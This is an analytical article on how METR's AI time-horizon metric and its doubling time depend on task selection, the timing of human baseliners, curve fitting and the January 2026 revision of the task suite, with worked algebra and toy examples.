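# How task choice, human timing and curve fitting shape the measured doubling time of AI time horizons

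## What a time horizon is and how a doubling time follows from it

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests the capabilities of AI systems and the dangers they could pose. In March 2025 it began to express capability as a length of time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave the same software and research tasks to skilled people and to AI systems, and timed the people. They then estimated each AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. A line fitted through the leading models of those six years showed the time horizon doubling every 207 days, or just under seven months,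 with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

The resulting chart became one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that the *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law and that it helped campaigners argue for slowing AI development. METR has kept measuring, most recently in the November 2026 report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and fits to newer models give a doubling time nearer four months. These figures all depend on choices about which tasks to use, how to time people and what curve to fit. Some of those choices greatly change every model's horizon but barely affect the doubling time. Once the terms are defined, a little algebra shows which choices these are.

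### From attempts at tasks to a horizon

METR tests AI agents, each made up of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, returns the results of its actions and lets it take multiple steps. METR gives every agent the same task suite, which in 2025 held 170 tasks ranging from a second to many hours of work. The agent attempts each task about eight times, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

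Each task also has a human time, which METR calls task length. This is the time a skilled person new to the task needs to complete it. METR pays people, called baseliners, to do the task while being timed. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would the ordinary mean. Where METR has no usable successful attempt, it uses an estimate. The baseliners know their field but not the particular project, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already worked on the code every day would often be faster.

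AI agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's first announcement of the work, reported that the models of the day almost always succeeded on tasks that took people under four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that took people more than about four hours. An agent's success curve gives its probability of success as a function of human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the fitted curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the human time at which it crosses 80%.

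METR uses a logistic curve, the usual S-shape for outcomes that are either success or failure. It is easiest to handle in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Log-odds are zero at 50% and about 1.4 at 80%. In these units the curve becomes a straight line:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)

With human time in minutes, a is the agent's log-odds of success on a one-minute task, because log₂(1) is zero. The slope, b, is how much the log-odds fall each time human time doubles. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average slope on the original suite is roughly 0.6, so each doubling of human time divides an agent's odds of success by about 1.8.

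Nguyen and Fithian give a more formal definition, which treats tasks as draws from a wider distribution. Their success curve gives an agent's average chance of success over all tasks in that distribution that have a given human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve reaches a chosen probability. It therefore depends on both the agent and the task distribution, so the same agent can have a different horizon on other work.

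METR fits the success curves without using release dates. It then takes the frontier models, those whose horizon was the longest measured when they were released, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons against release date. The doubling time is the calendar time in which the horizon on that line doubles. Fitting the success curves doesn't force the points to lie on a line, so the exponential pattern is a finding about the models tested.

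### Two common misreadings

A twelve-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people twelve hours, not to how long an agent can work unattended. METR explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, a lead author on the 2025 paper, described the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Because the labour must be serial, METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out. Solving them all in a week of continuous running would therefore be no evidence that an agent can do thousand-hour tasks.

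The other mistake is to treat the horizon as a line below which the agent can be trusted. At the horizon itself it fails half the time, and the improvement on shorter tasks is gradual. The formula gives these success rates for two imaginary agents, both with a 50% time horizon of two hours:

| Human time of the task | Success with slope 0.6 | Success with slope 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 71% |
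| 30 minutes | 77% | 65% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 57% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 43% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 35% |

Even the agent with the more typical slope fails about one time in seven on tasks an eighth as long as its horizon. In a note, Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or more, particularly where mistakes are damaging and hard to spot. METR does not publish horizons at 99% reliability. Kwa estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of human completion times, almost none of them faulty.

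The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average over tasks, and an AI's chance of success on any one of them can be far from 50%. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks that take people equally long evidently differ a lot in how hard they are for an AI.

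### How a doubling time follows from the slope

At the 50% horizon, h, the log-odds are zero. Putting zero on the left of the formula gives

log₂(h) = a / b

Now suppose that all models share the slope b, and that from one frontier model to the next a rises by r per month. Then log₂(h) rises by r/b per month. One doubling is a rise of exactly 1 in log₂(h), so

doubling time = b / r months

If b = 0.6 and r = 0.1, a model with a = 3.6 has log₂(h) = 6 and a horizon of 64 minutes. Six months later, a is 4.2, log₂(h) is 7 and the horizon is 128 minutes, so the doubling time is six months. Six months of progress multiply the odds of success on any given task by 1.8, and doubling the human time divides them by 1.8, so the two effects cancel.

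If r stays at 0.1 and the slope halves to 0.3, the doubling time drops to three months. The models' odds of success on any given task still grow by 10.5% a month, but each doubling of human time now adds only half as much difficulty, so the same improvement lengthens the time horizon more. A short doubling time can therefore come from fast progress or from a weak link between human time and difficulty, and the doubling time alone isn't enough to tell which.

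METR encountered this problem when it applied the method to other benchmarks. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, METR could not estimate a slope, so it assumed 0.6. It then tested that assumption on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems for which it could also fit the slope directly. The fitted slope was much higher than 0.6, and assuming 0.6 made horizons appear to grow faster than they did in the direct fit. This matches the formula, in which a b that is too small gives a doubling time that is too short. If human time barely predicts difficulty, b approaches zero and so does the doubling time. To avoid this, METR excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the models on it have slopes below 0.25.

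The derivation also gives the 80% horizon. Success at 80% corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, so log₂ of the 80% horizon is (a − 1.39)/b, which is 1.39/b doublings below the 50% horizon. With b = 0.6 the gap is 2.3 doublings, or a factor of five, which fits the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues measured. With b = 0.3 it would be a factor of 25. If b stays constant across models, so does the gap, and both horizons must double at the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 204 days for the 80% horizon and 207 days for the 50% horizon. They offer this as a check that the choice of 50% does not drive the trend, but the check is weak. Both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so their doubling times could have differed much only if slopes had drifted over the years.

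Such drift is possible because METR's standard method fits a separate slope for each model. Two models might both have a = 3.6, which is 97% success on one-minute tasks, but if one has a slope of 0.6 and the other 0.5, their horizons are 64 and 147 minutes. If newer models tended to have shallower slopes, part of the growth in horizons would come from that, and b/r would no longer give the doubling time exactly. There is some support for assuming a common slope, though. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compared a range of curves by how well each predicted results on tasks held back from the fit, and the version with a single slope for all models did best. The formula also requires r to be constant. If a rises at an increasing rate, the doubling time shrinks over time and no single figure describes it.

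Some sources, including the METR note just mentioned, write the curve with natural logarithms of human time instead of logarithms to base 2, which gives a larger slope for the same curve. The natural-log slope is the per-doubling slope divided by 0.693, so 0.6 becomes 0.87. Using 0.87 in b/r by mistake would turn a six-month doubling time into one of nearly nine months.

### Where a design choice can enter

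If METR's baseliners were all slow, so that every recorded human time was c times too long, every horizon would also be c times too long. In the formula, the slope would stay the same and a would rise by b × log₂(c) for each model. The monthly rise r and the doubling time would not change. Forecast dates would shift only by the time the trend takes to grow by a factor of c. METR's original announcement put this shift at about two years for a tenfold error, because a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings of seven months each.

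A later reanalysis supports this. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) shifted human times systematically by as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's. This changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in that and every other variation in the post.

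Task choice can be harmless in the same way. If the tasks in a suite happen to be easy for their length, every model's horizon is longer, old and new, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their trend more than any single horizon on it. The doubling time is also much more precise than a single horizon. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, while the interval on the original doubling time is roughly 19% either side.

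A choice changes the doubling time only if it shifts the horizons of newer models by a different factor from those of older ones. This can happen in three ways. The tasks used may suit newer models better than older ones, which alters r. The recorded human times may be off by a larger factor for long tasks than for short ones, which stretches the scale and alters b. And the assumed curve may distort some models' horizons more than others, for instance when a model's horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite and few results constrain it.

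An uneven error in task times distorts the doubling time less when the trend is measured over a longer stretch. Suppose recorded times are correct up to one hour and then drift upwards, until a 16-hour task is recorded as taking 32 hours. If models' true horizons grew from one hour to 16, they doubled four times, but their measured horizons doubled five times, so the measured doubling time is 20% too short. If the trend starts at GPT-2's two seconds instead, the same error adds one doubling to about fifteen, and the measured doubling time is only about 6% too short.

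## Choosing tasks from a few seconds to many hours

To put GPT-2 and a current agent on one scale, METR needs a suite in which each passes some tasks and fails others. If an agent fails every task, the fitted curve's 50% point could be arbitrarily low and still match the results, so the agent has no measurable horizon. The same is true of an agent that passes every task, because its 50% point could be arbitrarily high. GPT-2's horizon is two seconds and o3's is 110 minutes, nearly twelve doublings longer, so the suite needs tasks ranging from under two seconds to over 110 minutes.

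Ordinary benchmarks cover a much narrower range. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein explains that the problems in a benchmark tend to be about equally hard, so models go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them. To follow progress over many years, people had to switch to harder benchmarks and judge for themselves how much harder each one was.

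### Three collections of tasks

METR built its 2025 suite from three collections. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) has 66 items that take people between 1 and 30 seconds. Each is a single step of a software developer's work: choosing the right file, deciding which team should handle an alert, routing a request, completing a word of code, or doing a small sum. METR staff wrote 71 items without running any models on them, then dropped those that more than one baseliner failed.

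HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) covers the middle and much of the top of the range of task lengths, with 97 tasks of one minute to 30 hours in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The agent gets written instructions, a command line and usually some starting files. RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench) adds seven open-ended machine learning problems. People had a fixed eight hours for each, so METR rates them all at eight hours and counts an agent as successful if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

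Most of these examples come from Kwa and colleagues:

| Human time | Collection | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | SWAA | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | HCAST | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | HCAST | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | HCAST | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
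| 8 hours | HCAST | Make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster, using custom code for graphics processors |
| 8 hours | RE-Bench | Repair a language model with a scrambled table of word representations |

The 170 tasks do not cover the range evenly. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post from December 2025 on LessWrong, counts 14 tasks between one and four hours, only six of them above two hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) counts another 14 of eight hours or more. Subtraction gives the rest:

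| Human time | Doublings covered | Tasks | Tasks per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 seconds | 4.9 | 66 | 13 |
| 30 seconds–1 minute | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 minute–1 hour, and 4–8 hours | 6.9 | 76 | 11 |
| 1–4 hours | 2 | 14 | 7 |
| 8–30 hours | 1.9 | 14 | 7 |

The suite is about half as dense among its longest tasks as among its shortest. It is also sparse around one minute, more so than the table suggests, because most SWAA items take under 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take over four minutes. GPT-3.5 passed 95% of SWAA and 1% of HCAST, so its horizon must lie in this gap, but hardly any results show where.

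Many tasks are variants of one another, such as building a 3×3 crossword and building a 5×5 one. METR groups such variants into families. An agent that can do one variant can often do the others, so ten variants are much weaker evidence than ten unrelated tasks. METR therefore gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n when fitting the success curve, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. SWAA supplies 39% of the tasks but has only five families, so it receives at most about a quarter of the total weight.

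METR's square-root rule is a compromise between weighting every task equally and weighting every family equally. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the first measures how an agent would do on a task drawn at random from the suite, while the second measures how it would do on a family drawn at random. Kwa and colleagues tried other weightings and found that the trend was not sensitive to the choice.

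### What the shortest tasks do for the trend

The 2019 end of the trend depends almost entirely on SWAA. GPT-2 passed 40% of the SWAA items and GPT-3 passed 65%, but GPT-3 passed none of the HCAST tasks. METR could not run GPT-2 on the longer tasks because the model can't take in enough text at once. It entered zeros for them because the far stronger GPT-3 had scored zero, which is a reasonable assumption. Some of the two models' SWAA successes must be luck, since a random guess is right a quarter of the time on some of the multiple-choice items, and METR's curve does not correct for guessing. Kwa and colleagues say that this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and not meaningfully.

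Without SWAA, the early models drop out of the trend, which can shift the forecast by years. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) refitted the trend using only the HCAST tasks that METR had kept fully private, and found that agents would reach month-long tasks in mid-2039, about a decade later than METR's forecast. METR's Megan Kinniment replied that the filter had also removed every task under a minute, and with them the horizons of all models from before 2023, leaving two years of data instead of six. When abstractapplic restored SWAA and the early models, the date moved to mid-2030. Kinniment added that METR had once drawn its own graph from HCAST alone, using models released within six months of each other. Extending that line by 12 months gave a 95% interval for the horizon from 30 minutes to two years, and METR built SWAA to fix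 this.

SWAA is not a very good collection of tasks. In a note for METR, Kwa rates it below some easy non-software benchmarks, such as the school maths problems of GSM8K. He defends it by saying that the slope of the trend is "pretty similar" whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds, which slightly understates the difference. If the line were fitted to GPT-2 and o3 alone, raising GPT-2's horizon from two seconds to three would lengthen the doubling time by about 5%, and lowering it to half a second would shorten the doubling time by about 15%. The actual fit includes ten other models, so the real effect would be smaller.

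Kwa and colleagues also estimated the doubling time without SWAA, using only HCAST, RE-Bench and models from 2023 onwards. They found a doubling time of 172 days, against 207 for the full period, a difference within the margin of error. The short SWAA tasks are therefore not the source of the exponential trend, though they make the estimate of its long-run pace far more precise.

### The charge that the exponential is built in

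*How to game the METR plot* criticizes the suite's longer tasks. In 2025 the best models' horizons rose from about one hour to about four, a range in which the suite has 14 tasks. Descriptions of the HCAST tasks are public, and many in this range are cybersecurity contests or machine learning exercises, which AI companies train for anyway. A company could therefore raise its models' measured horizons by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to, and solving one or two more tasks would make a visible difference.

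In the post's example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours, yet received a 50% horizon of 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks between two and four hours, which pulled the curve down. The author suspects that Anthropic had held back on cybersecurity training for safety reasons, but chance alone could explain the failures. With a horizon of 59 minutes and a slope of 0.6, an agent should pass a task of nearly three hours about 29% of the time and fail all six of a set of unrelated ones about 13% of the time. If the six tasks resemble one another, failing all of them is even more likely. Either way, the example supports the complaint that six tasks are too few.

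The post's author then estimated horizons using only each model's overall HCAST score and the list of task lengths, without knowing which tasks any model had passed, and assumed the same fixed slope for every model. The result was again a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The author concluded that the steady doubling follows "almost tautologically" from assuming a logistic curve.

A METR researcher, speaking in a personal capacity, responded in the comments by replacing the logistic with a crude straight line in log time. Some of the fits were very bad, but the horizons still grew exponentially. The researcher attributed this to the tasks being spread roughly evenly in log time and models' raw scores on them rising at a roughly steady rate. It also helps that longer tasks are consistently harder for models. Another commenter had estimated each horizon using only tasks of similar length,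 with no overall curve, and found a similar trend with wider error bars.

The post's author accepted that the logistic probably doesn't matter. Other commenters then made a better version of the objection, which the reply hadn't ruled out. If spacing tasks evenly in log time turns steady gains in score into steady doublings of the horizon, the exponential trend may be a result of METR's choice of tasks. One commenter noted that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75% on the suite, GPT-5 70% and o3 66%, so on a chart of plain scores, a year of enormous investment would seem to have produced a gain of about ten points. On METR's chart, the same results show the horizon tripling.

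### A toy suite of fifteen doublings

We can test this with a made-up suite. Its 150 tasks range from one second to 2¹⁵ seconds (about nine hours), with ten tasks in each doubling of length. Suppose that every agent's success really follows a logistic curve with a slope of 0.6.

If an agent's horizon is well inside the range of task lengths, its failures on tasks shorter than the horizon roughly balance its successes on longer ones, so its overall score is close to the share of tasks shorter than its horizon. Each doubling of the horizon adds one fifteenth, or 6.7 percentage points, to the score. A score five points higher means a horizon about 1.7 times as long, and a score nine points higher means one about 2.5 times as long. These ratios are close to the twofold and threefold gaps METR measured between Opus 4.5 and the two older models. The post is therefore partly right, because the score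 nearly determines the horizon for a given list of task lengths.

But the spacing of the tasks does not determine how scores change over time. If scores rise by ten points a year, the horizon doubles every eight months. If the gain drops to five points a year, the doubling time becomes 16 months, and if scores stop rising, the horizon stops growing. METR had to measure scores to find that they rose steadily from 2019 to 2025.

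Adding 60 tasks of about a minute or less to the toy suite gives each of the lowest six doublings 20 tasks. An agent with a horizon of 8.5 minutes and a later one with a horizon of 68 minutes score 60% and 78% on the even suite. With the extra short tasks they score 70% and 84%, so the gap shrinks from 18 points to 14, which makes progress look slower. The horizons don't change, because the fitted curve describes the chance of success at a given task length. The first agent still has a 50% chance on an 8.5-minute task, however many ten-second tasks are in the suite, and the later agent's horizon is still three doublings longer.

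The same holds if a builder spaces tasks evenly in ordinary time rather than log time, say one every few minutes up to nine hours. Most tasks would then take hours. Scores would stay low for years and then climb steeply, while the horizon went on doubling at the same pace. One of METR's authors made a similar point in the comments on *How to game the METR plot*, saying that the suite's tasks have to span many orders of magnitude in length but need not be exactly evenly spread.

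Spacing does affect precision. With d tasks per doubling near the horizon and slope b, the standard error of the horizon is about 1/√(d × b) doublings, if each task gives one independent result and the slope is known. Repeated attempts at the same task don't help much, since they tend to have the same result. Ten tasks per doubling give a 95% interval of about a factor of 1.7 in each direction. Seven per doubling, as in METR's one-to-four-hour band, give a factor of 1.9. METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in its horizons, "often a factor of 2 in both directions", which is close to the toy suite's uncertainty.

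The formula also helps to judge the complaint about 14 tasks. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, tasks between one and four hours would supply only about 29% of the information in an evenly spaced suite, while tasks between 15 minutes and 16 hours would supply about 72%. So those 14 tasks alone did not set the horizons of 2025. But using the information from the other tasks means trusting the curve to connect tasks of very different lengths.

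A band of task lengths with few tasks affects the doubling time most when the whole trend lies inside it. At seven tasks per doubling, each horizon has a standard error of about half a doubling. If the errors of two agents are independent, the growth between them is uncertain by about 0.7 of a doubling. That uncertainty is about a third of the growth if the agents are two doublings apart, as the frontier models at the start and end of 2025 roughly were, but 6% if they are twelve apart. Both figures are somewhat too high, because agents share the same tasks and their errors partly cancel. If the few tasks in a band happen to be hard for their length, successive models will also seem to stall below the band and then jump once one of them gets past it.

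### When the curve is wrong

The finding that task spacing doesn't affect the horizon depends on fitting the right curve. Suppose an analyst calculates horizons directly from scores in the toy suite, assuming that an agent passes every task up to its horizon and none beyond it, but the agents actually fail one in twenty of the tasks below their horizons, at random.

If two agents have true horizons six and twelve doublings above one second, they pass 57 and 114 tasks in the even suite, and the analyst places them at 5.7 and 11.4 doublings. Measured growth is 5.7 doublings instead of six, so the doubling time comes out 5% too long. With the 60 extra short tasks, the same agents pass 114 and 171, which the analyst reads as 5.7 and 11.1 doublings. Measured growth falls to 5.4 doublings, and the doubling time comes out 11% too long. The extra tasks give the later agent more chances to slip on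 something easy, and each slip shortens the horizon estimated from the analyst's curve.

METR's own curve has a similar weakness, but the error can go the other way. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. Those failures flatten the fitted curve, which can make it cross 50% at a longer task length. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved. The number of short tasks in a suite can thus affect a horizon of many hours. The effect is largest for agents whose horizons are close to the suite's longest tasks, which are usually the newest agents. Nguyen and Fithian found another misfit for tasks of two to 30 minutes, which get hardly any harder for AI as they get longer.

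### Tasks just out of reach

The tasks at each length in the toy suite are also assumed to be a fair sample, but METR's may not be. In his note for METR, Kwa says that its staff, like most benchmark developers, mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within one or two years. They try to make the tasks equally fair to people and models, but he says some selection bias is possible.

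Such a bias would probably make the measured doubling time too short by exaggerating the improvement from today's models to the next ones. When choosing software problems that take a person eight hours, a builder with this bias leaves out those that today's models already solve, which makes these models look weaker at that length than they are. The builder also leaves out problems that seem out of reach for years to come, which makes the next models look stronger than they are.

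Any bias of this kind falls mainly on the longer tasks, because METR wrote the short SWAA tasks years after GPT-2, without looking at model performance, and the newest models already passed nearly all of them. If every part of the suite had instead been chosen to be just beyond the reach of the models of its time, much of the bias would cancel. Like an uneven error in task times, the bias would distort a short trend more than a long one. If it doubled measured horizons only at the top of the range, the doubling time would be 8% too short over the twelve doublings since GPT-2, but a third too short over two doublings.

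METR has no rigid rule for admitting tasks to the suite. When it announced a revised suite in January 2026, it described the trend as "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

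## What changed when the task suite was revised and reached its ceiling

METR revised its task suite in January 2026 and measured many of the same models on both the old suite, TH1, and the new one, TH1.1. Comparing the results shows how much the tasks alone move the trend. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, increasing the total from 170 to 228. The added tasks all came from HCAST and were not in the original paper, but had since passed METR's quality checks. Of the altered tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new human time and 13 both. According to METR, the tasks it altered or removed mostly had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring, or loopholes that let an agent get credit without doing the work.

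The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31. TH1.1 kept all 66 SWAA tasks, which take people seconds. Of its 162 other tasks, 73 are new, so the part of the suite that matters for recent models changed much more than the totals suggest.

METR then fitted the trend again. The ranges in brackets are its confidence intervals, where it gave them:

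| Models in the fit | Doubling time on TH1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, using TH1 values for models from before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The TH1 fit of 196 days covers models released up to November 2025. Kwa and colleagues, whose data ended with o3, had found 207.

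For models released since 2023, the new tasks shortened the doubling time by 21%, from 165 days to 131, which raises the horizon's yearly growth from 4.6-fold to sevenfold. The old tasks already gave a doubling time of 109 days for models released since 2024, or about tenfold growth a year. Some readers still took the revision as news that AI progress was much faster than they had thought. One post, *METR Time Horizons*, put the current pace at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. On the old tasks, starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time by 44%, and switching to the new tasks shortens it by another 19%.

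### Which horizons moved

METR's announcement gives horizons on both suites for six models that were at the frontier when they came out:

| Model | Released | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4, updated version | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | +0.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | +0.4 |
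| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | +0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | +0.1 |

(METR's TH1 figure for o3 had by then come down from the 110 minutes in the original paper.)

The revision lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, so the estimates now show more doublings over the same period. For example, the updated GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out 21 months apart. Between them, the horizon grew from 8.5 to 138 minutes on TH1, which is 4.0 doublings of 5.2 months each, and from 3.6 to 214 minutes on TH1.1, which is 5.9 doublings of 3.6 months each. About two thirds of the extra doublings come from the lower estimate for the updated GPT-4.

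The effect is largest for that pair. Between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, 32 months apart, the time horizon doubles 5.7 times on the old suite and 6.5 times on the new one, so the doubling time shortens by only 12%. A straight line through all six models gives a doubling time of 172 days on TH1 and 137 on TH1.1, which is 20% shorter. METR's own estimate fell by a similar amount, from 165 days to 131, but its two fits used somewhat different sets of models because it re-measured only 14 of its 33. The six-model fits use the same models on both suites, so the difference in models can't be the main cause of METR's drop.

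Lowering only the two GPT-4 values shortens the six-model line's doubling time from 172 days to 145, while raising only the four newer values shortens it to 161. The faster trend on TH1.1 therefore comes more from lower estimates of what AI could do in 2023 than from higher estimates of what it could do in 2025.

Small changes in GPT-4's success rate also move its horizon unusually far, because the horizon lies between two and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks in this range barely get harder as they get longer.

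### Why the trend since 2019 stayed the same

The unchanged doubling time of 196 days is weak evidence that the choice of tasks doesn't matter over the long run, because the earliest points are identical in both fits. METR did not test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, partly because they would have needed a substantially different scaffold. Instead, it "stitched" their old horizons onto the new ones.

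Those points strongly affect the slope of the line because they are so far from the others in time. The two GPT-4 versions are near the middle of the longer period. Lowering a point at the left end of a line makes it steeper, but lowering one near the middle mostly makes the points fit a straight line less well. METR did find that the stitched trend was slightly less linear. Adding just GPT-2, at two seconds, to the six-model calculation gives doubling times of 195 days on TH1 and 187 days on TH1.1, which reduces the change from 20% to 4%.

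Retesting GPT-2 and GPT-3 would probably not have changed their horizons much, since METR did not add or remove any of the SWAA tasks that determine them. GPT-3.5's horizon might have changed more. So the long-run doubling time is less sensitive to this revision, but it matches exactly across the two suites partly because METR reused old measurements.

METR points out that the new estimate of 131 days is within the old suite's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days for models since 2023, though only just. It adds that the interval describes how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. But TH1.1 kept 155 of the original 170 tasks, 102 of them unaltered. Replacing only part of a suite should move the result less than replacing all of it, so the shift was bigger than its position inside the interval suggests.

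### The change in test software

At the same time, METR switched the software it uses to run its agents from Vivaria, which it built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. The two can give an agent different prompts and tools, so a model might do better in one than in the other.

To check this, METR ran five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, where their horizons were 9.2 and 94 minutes, compared with 6.0 and 78 minutes in Inspect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a longer horizon in Inspect, at 164 minutes compared with 122 in Vivaria, but the difference in its scores was not statistically significant. The horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 differed by less than 10%. METR found a significant difference on only three individual tasks, and no systematic pattern among the outliers. It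 concluded that the new tasks and random variation between runs explained most of the changes in horizons, and that the software explained a relatively small share.

The switch from Vivaria to Inspect may account for a larger share of the change in the recent doubling time. On the old tasks, the time horizon doubled 5.0 times between GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and Opus 4.5 when measured in Vivaria, and 5.5 times when measured in Inspect. With the tasks unchanged, the switch shortens the doubling time from 113 days to 102, or by 9%, which is about half the shortening METR found for models since 2024. However, most of this difference depends on the single result for GPT-4o, and the gap between Vivaria and Inspect was smaller on the new tasks. METR compared three models on those tasks and measured time horizons of 6 minutes in Vivaria and 5 in Inspect for GPT-4o, 56 and 57 for Claude 3.7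 Sonnet, and 116 and 119 for o3.

The first GPT-4's horizon dropped by 35%. The change of software can't explain this, because METR had tested the model on the new tasks in Vivaria before OpenAI retired it.

### How new tasks can speed up the trend

METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably come from "a slightly different distribution of difficulty". The pattern of falls and rises would fit well if the new tasks of a few minutes are hard for their length and the new tasks of several hours are easy for theirs. Difficulty would then rise more slowly with human time, which would shorten the doubling time, b/r. A slope of 0.48 instead of 0.60 would shorten it from 165 days to 132, even if the models' monthly improvement stayed the same.

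Repairs to faulty tasks could have a similar effect. Suppose a bug in the scorer makes it impossible to pass a three-hour task that GPT-5 might otherwise have solved but GPT-4 would have failed anyway. Fixing the bug would raise GPT-5's horizon and leave GPT-4's unchanged.

The 131-day doubling time corrects an error in the 165-day figure to the extent that task repairs drove the change. To the extent that the change came from adding a different mix of tasks, both figures are right for their own mix, and neither is a better measure of the pace of AI progress. METR's published comparison doesn't separate the two effects. METR considers TH1.1 an improvement overall, and worth a slight change in what the time horizon measures.

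### Reaching the ceiling

The added long tasks temporarily made the newest horizons more precise. The top of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate on TH1 to 2.3 times on TH1.1, where the estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes and the interval ran from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this prediction already seemed much too conservative. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the suite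 had too few very long tasks and was nearly saturated.

A suite is saturated when the best models pass so many of its tasks that it can no longer measure how good they are. On an ordinary benchmark, scores bunch together just below the maximum. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that a time horizon estimate can instead keep rising, but its upper limit becomes very uncertain. The longest tasks in TH1.1 take people about 30 hours, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon has only 1.3 doublings of harder tasks above it. One of the longest is to fix the control software of a four-wheeled robot so that it follows curved paths quickly even when its wheels slip.

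The result becomes sensitive to one or two tasks, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent passes 70% of the tasks that take about eight hours and ten of the 20 tasks that take about 24 hours. A logistic curve through those two success rates crosses 50% at 24 hours, so that is the agent's 50% horizon. If the agent passes 11 of the 24-hour tasks, the horizon rises to 34 hours, and if it passes 12, to 66 hours. If the suite included tasks of 50 or 100 hours, the agent's failures on them would lower the curve at those lengths. Without such tasks, the horizon depends on extending a shallow curve beyond the longest tasks in the suite.

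METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, before correcting its curve fitting in March 2026. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed that estimate to eight hours or 20.

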